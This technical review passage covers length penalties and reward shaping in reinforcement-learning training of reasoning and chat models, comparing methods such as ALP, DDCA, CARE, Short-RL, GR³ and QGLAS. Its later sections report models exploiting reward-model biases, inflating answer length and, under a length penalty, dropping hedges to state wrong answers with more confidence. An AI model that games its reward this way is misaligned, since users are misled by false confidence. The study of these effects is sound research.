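*ERR+* (2026) tries the same compromise as Kimi k1.5, in which long wrong answers lose reward and short wrong answers gain nothing. But GRPO can still reinforce the short wrong answers, because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose a group has two short wrong answers that score 0 and two long ones that score −0.5. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the short answers each have an advantage of +1.

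Wei and colleagues favour longer answers on questions where every rollout is wrong, on the grounds that the model is still searching for a solution. Three training runs with this reward averaged 52.9% accuracy and varied by about a point, so it did not destabilize training. Lee and colleagues' published formula also favours longer wrong answers, but all three runs with it collapsed. One likely reason for the difference is how the two rewards treat right answers. Wei and colleagues' length reward peaks at the average length of the right answers, so a right answer gains nothing by being much shorter than the rest.

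## Adjusting the pressure to the question and to the stage of training

In theory, a fixed penalty per token already makes a model reason longer on hard questions, because the gain from further reasoning falls below the penalty sooner on easy ones. Lowering the penalty on hard questions should even waste tokens. If the penalty for a thousand tokens is 0.10 on easy questions and 0.02 on hard ones, the model will write another thousand on a hard question for a gain of 0.02, but stop on an easy one where they would have gained 0.09. Using those tokens on the easy question instead would raise accuracy at the same total length. Many methods nevertheless scale the penalty by difficulty, usually judged by how often the model's rollouts succeed.

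Models also adapt their response length to difficulty when the penalty isn't scaled by difficulty. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) divided each model's average length on its hardest 30% of problems by its average on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 2.41 for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had no length penalty, and 4.57 for a model that Arora and Zanette had trained with the same penalty coefficient on every question. Xiang and colleagues' difficulty-scaled penalty gave 5.35, only slightly more. The models had different starting points, and the test cut every response at 4,096 tokens.

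### Why training departs from the ideal

One reason to scale the length penalty is that GRPO changes the effective size of a fixed one when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. If a share p of the group's answers is right and the length term is small, that standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it doubles the penalty when 8 of 16 answers are right, and roughly quadruples it when 15 are right or only one is. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, point out that this makes the penalty weaker on questions of medium difficulty and stronger on questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The division magnifies the reward for correctness equally, so the balance between correctness and length within such a group doesn't change. But across the batch, more of the pressure for brevity comes from these very easy and very hard questions,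 and in groups that are all right or all wrong the penalty's coefficient cancels out.

Multiplying the penalty by p before the division only partly fixes the problem. A question with 15 right answers should get about twice the pressure of one with 8, but it gets nearly four times as much. Chen, Yuan and colleagues therefore normalize correctness and length separately, then apply the difficulty weight. GDPO later used the same order with fixed weights.

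The other reason to weaken the length penalty on hard questions is noise. The ideal policy depends on expected gains, but training estimates them from only 8 or 16 rollouts per question. On a hard question, perhaps two of those are correct, and which one is shorter is largely luck. A weaker penalty limits how much the model learns from this chance difference, and it lets correctness determine more of the update when correct answers are scarce.

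### Charging in proportion to the success rate

Xiang and colleagues call their method the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP). With K rollouts, of which a share p are right, the reward is

reward = A − βL · max(p, 1/K)

The length penalty applies to both right and wrong answers. The minimum of 1/K keeps a small penalty on questions that the model fails every time. The published formula uses the same symbol for the trace length and a normalizing constant, so the exact scale of β is uncertain.

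The main experiments set β to 10⁻⁷, so the penalty for a right answer of 4,000 tokens is at most 0.0004, which is negligible in a group with both right and wrong answers. If training used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, nearly all the shortening must have come from groups in which every answer was right, where the division magnifies even a tiny penalty. Scaling the penalty by the success rate would then hardly matter, because that rate is 1 in all of those groups. Consistent with this, raising β tenfold shortened answers by only 36% on MATH-500 and 8% on AIME. The division would also magnify the minimum penalty in all-wrong groups, which makes the 1/K floor riskier than it looks.

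After 100 training steps, DeepScaleR-1.5B used 646 tokens on MATH-500 instead of 2,326, and its accuracy went from 81% to 80%. On AIME it used 2,254 tokens instead of 3,906 and scored 24% instead of 22%. These tests capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which must have cut off many of the original model's AIME attempts, so the comparison favours the trained model.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) used the success rate more cautiously when training a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Their length penalty applies only in a soft zone just below the cap of about 16,000 tokens. Wrong answers receive the full penalty, while the penalty for right answers is multiplied by the success rate, so a long right answer to a question solved one time in eight receives an eighth of the full penalty. The model's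 outputs became 30–50% shorter and its accuracy rose on four benchmarks, but Pardinas and colleagues did not run matched comparisons with other difficulty-aware methods.

Another method, ASRR, penalizes length only when a group's success rate passes a threshold. *CODA* (2026) objects that this shortens answers without moving the saved effort to harder questions.

### Comparing right answers only with each other

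Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, blame two faults for the damage that length penalties do. They call the first the dilution of the length baseline. Suppose only right answers pay, at a rate of γ per token. Before any division, the advantage of a right answer of length L is

(1 − p) − γ(L − pL̄)

where L̄ is the average length of the right answers. The formula compares L with pL̄ instead of L̄, because the wrong answers count as zeros in the group's mean. If two of eight answers are right and they average 8,500 tokens, the baseline is only 2,125. At 0.05 per thousand tokens, an average right answer then loses 0.32 of its advantage of 0.75 for being "too long", although it is no longer than its peers.

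The second fault is that easy and hard problems get the same length penalty. A coefficient mild enough for hard problems leaves redundant reasoning on easy ones, and a stricter coefficient suppresses reasoning that the hard problems need.

Their remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes two advantages and combines them:

advantage = accuracy advantage − β × length advantage

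The accuracy advantage is an answer's reward, 1 or 0, minus the average reward of the other rollouts. The length advantage is zero for wrong answers. For right ones it is

p × (σ(z) − average σ(z) of the other right answers)

Here z is the answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the mean length of the right answers, and σ is the sigmoid function. The method does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so β and p keep their intended effect. Like Ning and colleagues' centred penalty, it can still favour a short approach that is right less often, though the factor p weakens this tendency on hard questions.

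Peng and colleagues trained with 8 rollouts per question on 2,470 competition problems. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2025 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO with a linear penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
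| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

Compared with training on correctness alone, the linear penalty lowered scores by 9 points on grade-school problems and by less than 2 on AIME. This is more consistent with the distortion that Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe than with the idea that a fixed coefficient mainly hurts hard questions.

The best direct evidence for scaling the penalty by difficulty comes from an ablation in which removing the factor p lowered AIME accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9% and saved only 6% of tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 did not change. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and in a separate test of the full method with three values of β, AIME accuracy was between 23.1% and 24.9%, below the 26.5% in the main results. A gap of a point or two therefore means little here.

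There is also evidence that scaling the penalty by the success rate could go too far. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that Arora and Zanette's penalty can cut easy answers until essential steps are missing, while failing to restrain the length of hard ones. The scaling concentrates the penalty even more on easy questions.

### Testing whether length helps

A success rate measures how hard a question is, not whether more reasoning would help. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of length by sampling 64 answers to each GSM8K and MATH500 problem from three Qwen3 models. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on problems that a model solved more than 75% of the time, and low at every length on those it solved at most 25% of the time. Length mattered mainly for the problems in between, where accuracy peaked at or slightly below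 the average length of the right answers.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a problem solved 5% of the time has little accuracy to lose at any length. He and colleagues also measured lengths relative to the right answers, which makes right answers cluster in the middle of the scale and can by itself produce a peak there. They left out problems with fewer than three right answers in 64, so their result doesn't rule out that much longer reasoning would help on the hardest problems. *Balancing the Reasoning Load* (2026) reports that accuracy on hard tasks typically peaks at longer lengths, and its method lengthens answers to those tasks.

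He and colleagues' method, Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation (CARE), sorts each group by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves:

reward = A + d · L/L_max

The direction d is −1 if the shorter half of the answers is more accurate, +1 if the longer half is, and 0 if they tie. L_max is the cap on length. If the answers are all right or all wrong, d is 0, so there is no length effect for the division to magnify.

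The next table shows the three methods applied to an easy question and a hard one, with eight rollouts each. ALP's penalty is at most 0.05 per thousand tokens, DDCA's β is 0.2, and CARE's cap is 16,000 tokens.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Four of 1,000 tokens, four of 2,000 | One of 8,000 tokens, one of 9,000 |
| Wrong answers | None | 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens |
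| ALP: change in reward for 1,000 more tokens | −0.05 | −0.0125 |
| DDCA: advantage of a longer right answer minus that of a shorter one | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| CARE: change in reward for 1,000 more tokens | 0 | +0.06 |

ALP and DDCA penalize length most on the easy question, where CARE has no effect. On the hard question, both right answers fall in the longer half, so CARE rewards length, and the wrong answer of 10,000 tokens earns 0.63. The position of two right answers is weak evidence for rewarding length, because they would land in the same half 43% of the time even if length made no difference. DDCA has a different problem when there are only two right answers. Each always lies one standard deviation from their mean, so the longer one would get the same penalty if it were only ten tokens longer than the other.

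He et al. trained with 16 rollouts and compared CARE with ALP and with GRPO rewarded only for correctness. The results are averages over four mathematics benchmarks with a 16,384-token limit.

| Model | Before training | Correctness only | ALP | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 | 42.3%, 9,862 | 43.8%, 8,154 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 | 54.8%, 7,767 | 54.9%, 7,389 | 57.4%, 6,907 |
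| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 | 58.6%, 8,371 | 58.8%, 8,292 | 59.6%, 7,707 |

ALP used almost as many tokens as plain GRPO here, and more on the smallest model. CARE used 8–11% fewer tokens than plain GRPO, but its lead in accuracy is less certain. When He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, CARE's average lead over plain GRPO was about 1.7 points on the smallest model and 0.6–0.7 on the other two.

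It's also unclear whether CARE's benefit comes from the direction signal. In a group of 16 with equal chances of right and wrong answers, the two halves will differ in accuracy 80% of the time even if length is irrelevant. He and colleagues tested the signal by recomputing it from random subsets of each group. When the full group gave a nonzero direction, subsets of eight rollouts gave the same direction about 74% of the time, and subsets of four did so 51% of the time. Weighting the length term by the size of the accuracy gap should have reduced this noise, but it gave slightly worse average results. Part of the benefit may come from removing length pressure in uniform groups.

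### Waiting until the model is ready

The same penalty can have different effects as training continues. He and colleagues also trained all three models with a fixed reward of A − L/L_max. Qwen3-1.7B's answers collapsed in length after about 35 steps. Qwen3-4B's answers shortened and then grew again, mainly because the wrong ones became longer. Qwen3-8B stayed fairly stable. A timetable that suits one model may therefore fail on another, which is a reason to adjust the penalty according to measured accuracy, as ACOER does.

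Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, apply what they call a lazy penalty, in a method named Short-RL. Applying Kimi k1.5's length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles had made answers collapse to very short outputs. Short-RL penalizes an answer only under three conditions:

- the answer is right;
- it is longer than the shortest right answer by more than a tolerance, usually 50 to 200 tokens;
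- accuracy in the current batch is no more than a few percentage points below its best level so far.

Correct answers within the tolerance get a bonus of 0.5. For those beyond it, the bonus follows Kimi k1.5's formula, calculated from the correct answers alone, so the longest correct answer gets −0.5. When accuracy falls too far, the length term is zero for all answers.

The bonus changes abruptly at the tolerance limit. With a tolerance of 200 tokens, if the longest right answer is 200 tokens longer than the shortest, both get a bonus of 0.5. If it is 201 tokens longer, the longest answer's bonus drops to −0.5.

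The accuracy condition doesn't measure competence either. A model that improved steadily from 10% accuracy would always be at its best level so far, so the penalty would be on from the start. In practice the penalty was often off early in training, but batch noise may explain some of this. Each batch in the logic runs had 8 questions with 8 rollouts each, and accuracy over 64 answers can easily vary by more than the 5-point allowance.

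On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B reached 93% accuracy with Short-RL and 79% with ordinary training, and by the end of training its answers averaged 535 tokens instead of 2,632. Over the whole of training, answers averaged 889 tokens with Short-RL instead of 1,477, so training took less compute. In three mathematics set-ups, answers during training were 11–33% shorter, and average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. Removing the tolerance, or leaving the penalty on regardless of accuracy, made answers shorter but less accurate.

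Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, also argue that accuracy should come first, but they decide question by question whether the model is ready for a length penalty. Their method, GRPO-λ, ranks the questions in each batch by success rate, applies Arora and Zanette's penalty to the top 20%, and rewards only correctness on the rest. Because the threshold is relative, a fifth of the questions are penalized for length even when the model does badly on all of them.

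Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with 16 rollouts per question. Applying the length penalty to every question worked for about 40 steps, then accuracy fell. When they evaluated it at the same step as GRPO-λ, this run averaged 68.5% on five benchmarks, with answers a tenth of their original length. GRPO-λ averaged 83.4%, up from 81.9% before training, with answers about half their original length. Groups where every answer is right will usually rank in the top fifth, so the method doesn't avoid the division problem. It may work because it limits how much of each batch can push towards shorter answers.

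Other schedules vary the pressure with training time. Chen, Yuan and colleagues multiply their penalty by a cosine wave that oscillates between 1 and 0, so that the model has periods in which it can explore longer reasoning. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model whose training alternates between phases with and without a length penalty. In the penalized phases, each question has a budget equal to the median length of earlier correct answers, and the penalty for exceeding it rises with the current success rate.

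### Choosing easier questions instead

A developer can also control the pressure through the training data. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 GPU-hours to compare choices of data, reward and optimization, mostly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their basic reward was 1 for a correct answer within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise, though rollouts could run to 16,000 tokens.

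Training went through two stages under every reward compared. In the first stage, length fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and accuracy often fell too. In the second, length levelled off while accuracy recovered. A developer who stops at the end of the first stage may therefore blame the penalty for a drop in accuracy that further training would reverse.

To test the effect of difficulty, Wu and colleagues split the questions by whether the model answered them correctly in more than half of eight attempts. Training only on the hard questions made length and accuracy collapse. Training only on the easy ones was stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about as good as after training on all the questions. The shorter style also carried over to programming, although all the training questions were mathematical.

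The paper attributes the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, but its reward gives every wrong answer zero, whatever its length. The paper's other explanation, that GRPO gives right answers large advantages when they are rare, fits better. Since only short right answers earn the reward, a few short attempts that happen to be right can dominate the update.

Training only on easy questions gives hard ones no weight, for correctness or for length. That may not suit stronger models. The DLER team at NVIDIA attributed its Nemotron model's drop on AIME to training data that was too easy. A question should therefore count as easy only if it is easy for the model being trained, so the developer has to measure difficulty again for each model.

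Some of the other findings concern which rollouts to leave out of the update:

- Leaving out all wrong answers made length collapse after about 400 steps, because the only remaining contrast was between short and long right answers. A correct-only length term still needs the wrong answers in the group, scoring zero.
- Leaving out right answers over 4,000 tokens, instead of scoring them zero, raised accuracy and made answers somewhat longer.
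- Leaving out everything over 4,000 tokens removed any reason to finish in time, and the model began to write overlong answers that were mostly wrong.
- Cutting off rollouts at the 4,000-token target gave the best trade-off.

Raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 24 shortened answers sooner and improved accuracy in mathematics, with little effect on programming. Setting the limit at the 90th percentile of correct answer lengths worked less well. It helped a small model when tests allowed only 4,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens the results were no better or worse than with a fixed limit, and training showed signs of instability.

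Wu and colleagues recommend tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during training, and testing accuracy at several token limits from 2,000 to 32,000. Kimi k1.5's length reward did best at 2,000 tokens but poorly at 32,000, so a test at one limit would have given a misleading ranking. With Wu and colleagues' final recipe, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers shrank from 6,900 tokens to 5,100 and its AIME 2025 accuracy stayed at 60.8%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a loss of two problems out of 30.

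### What a bad difficulty estimate does

Methods that estimate difficulty or readiness from the current group or batch need no extra rollouts, because GRPO already samples a group for each question. They differ in what they measure from those samples.

| Method | What it needs to know | Rollouts per question | If every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | Success rate | 16 or 32 (the paper gives both) | A small charge remains |
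| DDCA | Success rate and the lengths of right answers | 8 | No length term |
| CARE | Accuracy of the shorter and longer halves | 16 | No length term |
| Short-RL | Lengths of right answers and the best batch accuracy so far | 8 | No length term |
| GRPO-λ | Rank of the question's success rate in the batch | 16 | No length term |

ALP's main drawback is the number of rollouts it needs per question to estimate the solve rate reliably. With eight rollouts, a question that the model solves a quarter of the time will get four or more right answers in about one group in nine, and ALP will then apply at least twice the length penalty it should.

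Failures are harder to interpret. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, all the rollouts will fail in 66% of groups of 8 and in 44% of groups of 16. Such a group looks the same as one for a question that the model will never solve. A weak penalty lets the model keep generating useless tokens on questions it will never solve, while a strong one teaches it to give up on hard questions it could learn to solve.

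Pooling results from earlier checkpoints would give a better estimate, but that estimate goes out of date as the model improves. Even a large sample can still leave it unclear whether the model can solve a question, since a question it solves 1% of the time produces 64 failures in a row about half the time.

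## When quality is a graded score

A success rate and a length term applied only to correct answers both require answers that a program can mark right or wrong. For essays, advice and conversation, the quality reward is a graded score, usually from a reward model or a language model acting as a judge. These scores have no built-in threshold above which an answer is good enough to start rewarding brevity, and several answers to the same request may score almost the same.

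Extra words can also make an answer better. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained reward models to predict which of two answers people had preferred. An ordinary reward model was right 62.2% of the time, and its scores rose with length (a correlation of 0.51). Two existing corrections removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 59.1% and 57.9%. They also more than doubled the error rate on pairs that Bu and colleagues classed as length-sensitive, meaning that the longer answer served the user better. A model that learned from each question how much length should count reached 63.2%. But Bu and colleagues classed the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so the classes aren't independent evidence of which questions call for detail.

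Reward models can also be biased towards longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on concise and wordy versions of right answers to grade-school mathematics problems, each paired with a wrong answer. An older model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. But a bias measured on mathematics doesn't predict the effect of training on other tasks. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used one of the newer reward models to train Qwen3-8B on chat, and under plain GRPO, Qwen3-8B's answers doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

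### How a bonus for one answer changes the verdict on another

Suppose four answers to one request score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. GRPO compares each score with the mean, 0.73, so the two better answers have positive advantages. If the best answer is also short and gets a brevity bonus of 0.06, the mean rises to 0.745 and the answer that scored 0.74 now has a negative advantage.

| Quality score | Score minus mean | After a bonus for the best answer | After a bonus for the worst answer |
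|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.030 | −0.045 | **+0.015** |
| 0.72 | −0.010 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.74 | +0.010 | **−0.005** | **−0.005** |
| 0.76 | +0.030 | +0.075 | +0.015 |

Training now makes the 0.74 answer less likely, although its own reward has not changed. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of these numbers but not their signs. If the bonus goes to the worst answer instead, training reinforces that answer as strongly as the best one.

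Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) give the general condition in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. The advantage of an answer with no length bonus turns from positive to negative when its lead over the group's mean quality score is smaller than the group's average bonus. With graded scores, leads are often that small. With right-or-wrong rewards, a right answer in an evenly split group leads by 0.5. If only one answer in four gets a bonus, that bonus would have to exceed 2 to make the advantage of a right answer without one negative.

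To measure how often signs reverse, Weng and colleagues applied the same length formula to two versions of the rewards from stored groups of 16 rollouts. One version kept the graded scores, and the other converted them to 1 or 0 using four cut-offs. The formula reversed 11.73% of the signs under graded rewards and 0.30% under binary ones. Under graded rewards, the rate was 5.08% when the scores came from a learned reward model, 11.54% when they came from a language-model judge, and 18.56% when they came from a judge working from a list of criteria.

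The contrast is probably smaller in real mathematics training. The cut-offs mostly marked between a quarter and three quarters of each group as good, and reversals are rare in such groups. With 12 good answers out of 16, a good answer changes sign only if it is about 2.4 times as long as the group's average, but with 15 out of 16, which is common when a question is easy for the model, it changes sign at 1.3 times the average.

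### Three ways to add the length term

**Group Relative Length Control** (GRLC) comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A judge model compared each of 16 answers with its neighbours and scored them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Length grew quickly during training, mostly in the reasoning trace. The judge saw only the final answer, so a preference for long text could not explain most of that growth. GRLC therefore treats the trace and the answer separately. For each part it computes

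w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ is the length of that part, so w is 1 for the shortest in the group and 0 for the longest. With q as the quality score, the reward is

reward = q + 0.5(w_trace − mean w_trace) + 0.5(w_answer − mean w_answer)

The rollout with the shortest trace gets another 0.5 if its quality score is in roughly the top fifth of the group. The rollout with the shortest answer gets the same bonus on the same condition. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy.

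NVIDIA still uses group-relative penalties. In training *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small conversational model, it strengthened them when reasoning traces and answers grew longer. It then tightened and loosened the penalties in cycles while switching the filter for overlong rollouts on and off, which improved accuracy and still kept verbosity down. NVIDIA gives no figures for either result.

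**Group Relative Reward Rescaling** (GR³), from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, divides the quality score instead of adding to it:

reward = q / (1 + α · L / L̄)

Here L̄ is the group's average length. An answer that scores 0 gets 0 at any length, so with right-or-wrong rewards the formula penalizes length only in correct answers. With graded rewards, the length penalty grows with the answer's score. The GR³ paper also reports tests of a cut-off, where length was penalized only above a chosen score. Every cut-off gave lower rewards than plain GRPO and made answers shorter than they had been before training. GR³ needs scores of zero or more, because dividing a negative score would reward longer answers.

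The developer sets α to the largest value at which, in nearly every group, an answer with the top score and average length earns at least the group's mean reward. A top-scoring answer that is longer than average can still fall below the mean. The paper proves that when most of a group shares the top score, no positive α can keep all those answers above the mean.

**Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping** (QGLAS), by Weng and colleagues, leaves the rewards alone. It computes each advantage A from quality and then adds a bonus:

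new advantage = A + λh

The factor h is zero for any answer whose advantage is not already positive. For the others, let L_ref be their average length. Then

h = clip((L_ref − L) / L_ref, 0, 0.5) / 0.5

so an answer at or above L_ref gets nothing, one that is 10% shorter gets 0.2, and one at half of L_ref or less gets 1. No answer loses anything for its length, and a bonus for one answer has no effect on the others, so every advantage keeps its sign.

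The strength λ varies from group to group. Let s be the gap between the top score and the 25th percentile, and s₊ the gap between the best and worst of the favoured answers. In the main experiments,

λ = s × (0.6 − 0.3 · s₊/s)

with the ratio s₊/s limited to 1. Brevity therefore counts for most when the favoured answers are nearly tied on quality. (If training divides advantages by the standard deviation, λ is divided by it too.)

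The next table applies all three methods to the four answers, now with lengths, using the settings that Weng and colleagues compared. The advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, and the calculation assumes that the trace makes up the same share of each answer's tokens.

| Quality score | Tokens | Quality only | GRLC, strength 0.2 | GR³, α = 0.3 | QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 500 | −0.030 | **+0.170** | **+0.044** | −0.030 |
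| 0.72 | 1,100 | −0.010 | −0.050 | −0.023 | −0.010 |
| 0.74 | 900 | +0.010 | +0.050 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| 0.76 | 1,500 | +0.030 | **−0.170** | **−0.040** | +0.030 |

GRLC and GR³ both reinforce the worst answer and discourage the best. GR³ does this even though the group meets its calibration condition (0.76/1.3 = 0.585, which exceeds the mean reward of 0.564). QGLAS only narrows the gap between the two favoured answers. This is a harsh example because the best answer is the longest and the scores are very close. In a typical group from the QGLAS training runs, s was about ten times larger.

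### Results at matched compression

Weng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 13,000 open-ended prompts with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. The quality reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. For evaluation, they averaged scores on three benchmarks: IFBench, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard-v2, both judged by GPT-4.1.

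The study measures each method against a run trained on quality alone. Quality-gain retention is the share of that run's improvement over the original model that survives length control:

retention = (score of the method − original score) / (quality-only score − original score)

Compression rate is the percentage by which answers, including their traces, are shorter than those of the quality-only run. For QGLAS on Qwen3-4B, retention is (32.28 − 20.46) / (32.04 − 20.46), or 102%, and compression rate is 1 − 2,845/4,207, or 32.4%.

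| Training | Qwen3-4B | Retention | Compression | GLM-4.7-Flash | Retention | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5, 3,792 tokens | 0% | 9.9% | 43.0, 6,571 tokens | 0% | 8.7% |
| Quality only | 32.0, 4,207 | 100% | 0% | 60.3, 7,199 | 100% | 0% |
| GR³ | 29.2, 2,824 | 75.5% | 32.9% | 55.1, 4,780 | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| GRLC | 29.1, 2,877 | 74.9% | 31.6% | 54.8, 4,935 | 68.3% | 31.5% |
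| QGLAS | 32.3, 2,845 | 102.0% | 32.4% | 60.0, 4,904 | 98.4% | 31.9% |

QGLAS's lead over the other two methods looks solid on Qwen3-4B, where it held in all three training runs and under a second judge. The lead is less certain on GLM-4.7-Flash, where each method had only one run. QGLAS loses quality at higher compression. On Qwen3-4B, it retained 74% of the gain at 46% compression.

GR³ may do better with its inventors' settings. They list an α of 0.00133 for chat and 0.33 for mathematics, while Weng and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.00133, length changes a score by only about a thousandth. It could matter only when quality scores are nearly tied and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. That would explain why answers in the original chat runs first grew, then shrank once performance had levelled off. By the end of those runs,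 Qwen3-8B averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on an Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 2,343 tokens and 90.6 under plain GRPO. Weng and colleagues trained without the division, so they needed a much larger α to shorten answers.

Retention also depends on which benchmarks go into the average. On Qwen3-4B, quality-only training raised creative writing by 31.7 points and hard prompts by 5.4, and lowered IFBench by 2.3. A method can therefore score over 100% by doing well on creative writing, as QGLAS did, while falling slightly behind on the other two. Some of the gain also came from length influencing the judge. Adjusting for length reduced the improvement on hard prompts from 5.4 points to 1.6. With that adjustment, QGLAS scored 17.3 and quality-only training scored 16.6, a difference within the margin of error.

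### How much the signs matter

To test whether sign reversals cause the loss of quality, Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with three repaired versions of GR³, each of which changed an advantage only when its sign had reversed. At about the same compression, setting the advantage to zero raised retention from 75.5% to 86.8%, flipping its sign back raised it to 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage raised it to 80.0%. Reversals therefore cause some of the loss, but repairing them closes less than half of the gap to QGLAS.

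Results from other versions of QGLAS support the same conclusion. Replacing the adaptive λ with a constant preserved every sign but lowered retention to 82.0%. Moving the bonus from the advantages to the rewards reversed only about 1% of signs but still lowered retention to 87.9%. Letting answers with negative advantages earn the bonus lowered retention the most, to 74.6%. These results suggest that adjusting the bonus to the spread of scores matters about as much as preserving the signs.

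Keeping the sign of each answer also doesn't guarantee that training favours the better way of answering. Suppose a model has a short style and a long one, and each produces two answers in a group:

| Style | Tokens | Scores | Sum of advantages, quality only | Sum under QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 0.71 and 0.75 | −0.010 | +0.013 |
| Long | 1,500 | 0.72 and 0.76 | +0.010 | +0.010 |

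Quality alone favours the long style. QGLAS gives the better short answer a bonus of about 0.023, which is enough to favour the short style instead, even though no answer changes sign. The same difference between single answers and styles of answering weakened Ning and colleagues' centred penalty. The loss in this example is only 0.01 of quality, and the adaptive strength keeps such losses small when scores are well separated.

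### What preserving the sign cannot repair

QGLAS takes the quality reward as given. Weng and colleagues say that correcting a badly specified reward is a separate problem, but their own results include such a reward. Quality-only training lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on IFBench, which tests instruction following, from 53.0 to 40.1, and QGLAS brought it to 39.0. The model lost about a quarter of its original score, although its retention was 98.4%.

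On Qwen3-4B, changing the source of the quality reward had a larger effect than adding QGLAS. Training with the judge that had a list of criteria raised the IFBench score to 33.1, while training with the learned reward model lowered it to 26.9. Creative writing, however, reached only 28.9 with that judge, compared with 48.2 with the reward model. QGLAS retained 99.4% of the average gain under that judge and under a general language-model judge, and it preserved the strengths and faults of whichever reward it was combined with.

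A length penalty can also make a fault in the reward model more harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The pattern held over four training runs at each penalty strength.

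Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that removing one way to earn reward pushes training towards others. Leaving out hedges was one such way, since Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. A simpler possibility is that hedges and working take up tokens, so a penalty on every token discourages them even if the reward model has no preference about confidence. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

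No sign-preserving rule, including QGLAS, would prevent this. If the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above the group's mean, QGLAS keeps that answer's advantage positive and adds a bonus if the answer is short. Lamparth and colleagues prove that one can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because training changes which answers the model gives. They recommend measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness on the trained model's own answers.

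### When the answer grows and the reasoning does not

In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the reasoning trace grew although the judge's input did not include it. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent had the opposite problem in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, where the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. They were training Qwen3 base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on a mixture of mathematics, science and general conversation. For conversation, a reward model scored each response from −5 to 5. Zeng and colleagues attribute the growth to this model's tendency to score long answers higher.

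Zeng and colleagues applied a soft zone like DAPO's to the number of tokens by which the answer exceeded the reasoning trace. The penalty starts at 512 excess tokens and reaches its full size of 1 at 2,048. A penalty on total length would be a poor remedy for padded answers, because the model could reduce the penalty by cutting its reasoning and keeping the padding.

A second term penalizes the answer's length once it passes 1,024 tokens, and reaches about −1 at 4,096. Both terms count double in the reward, so together they can subtract up to about 4 points. With both terms, the trace and the answer grew together, and answers were shorter than in the run without them. Zeng and colleagues compared the two runs only on length, so the penalty's effect on quality is unknown.

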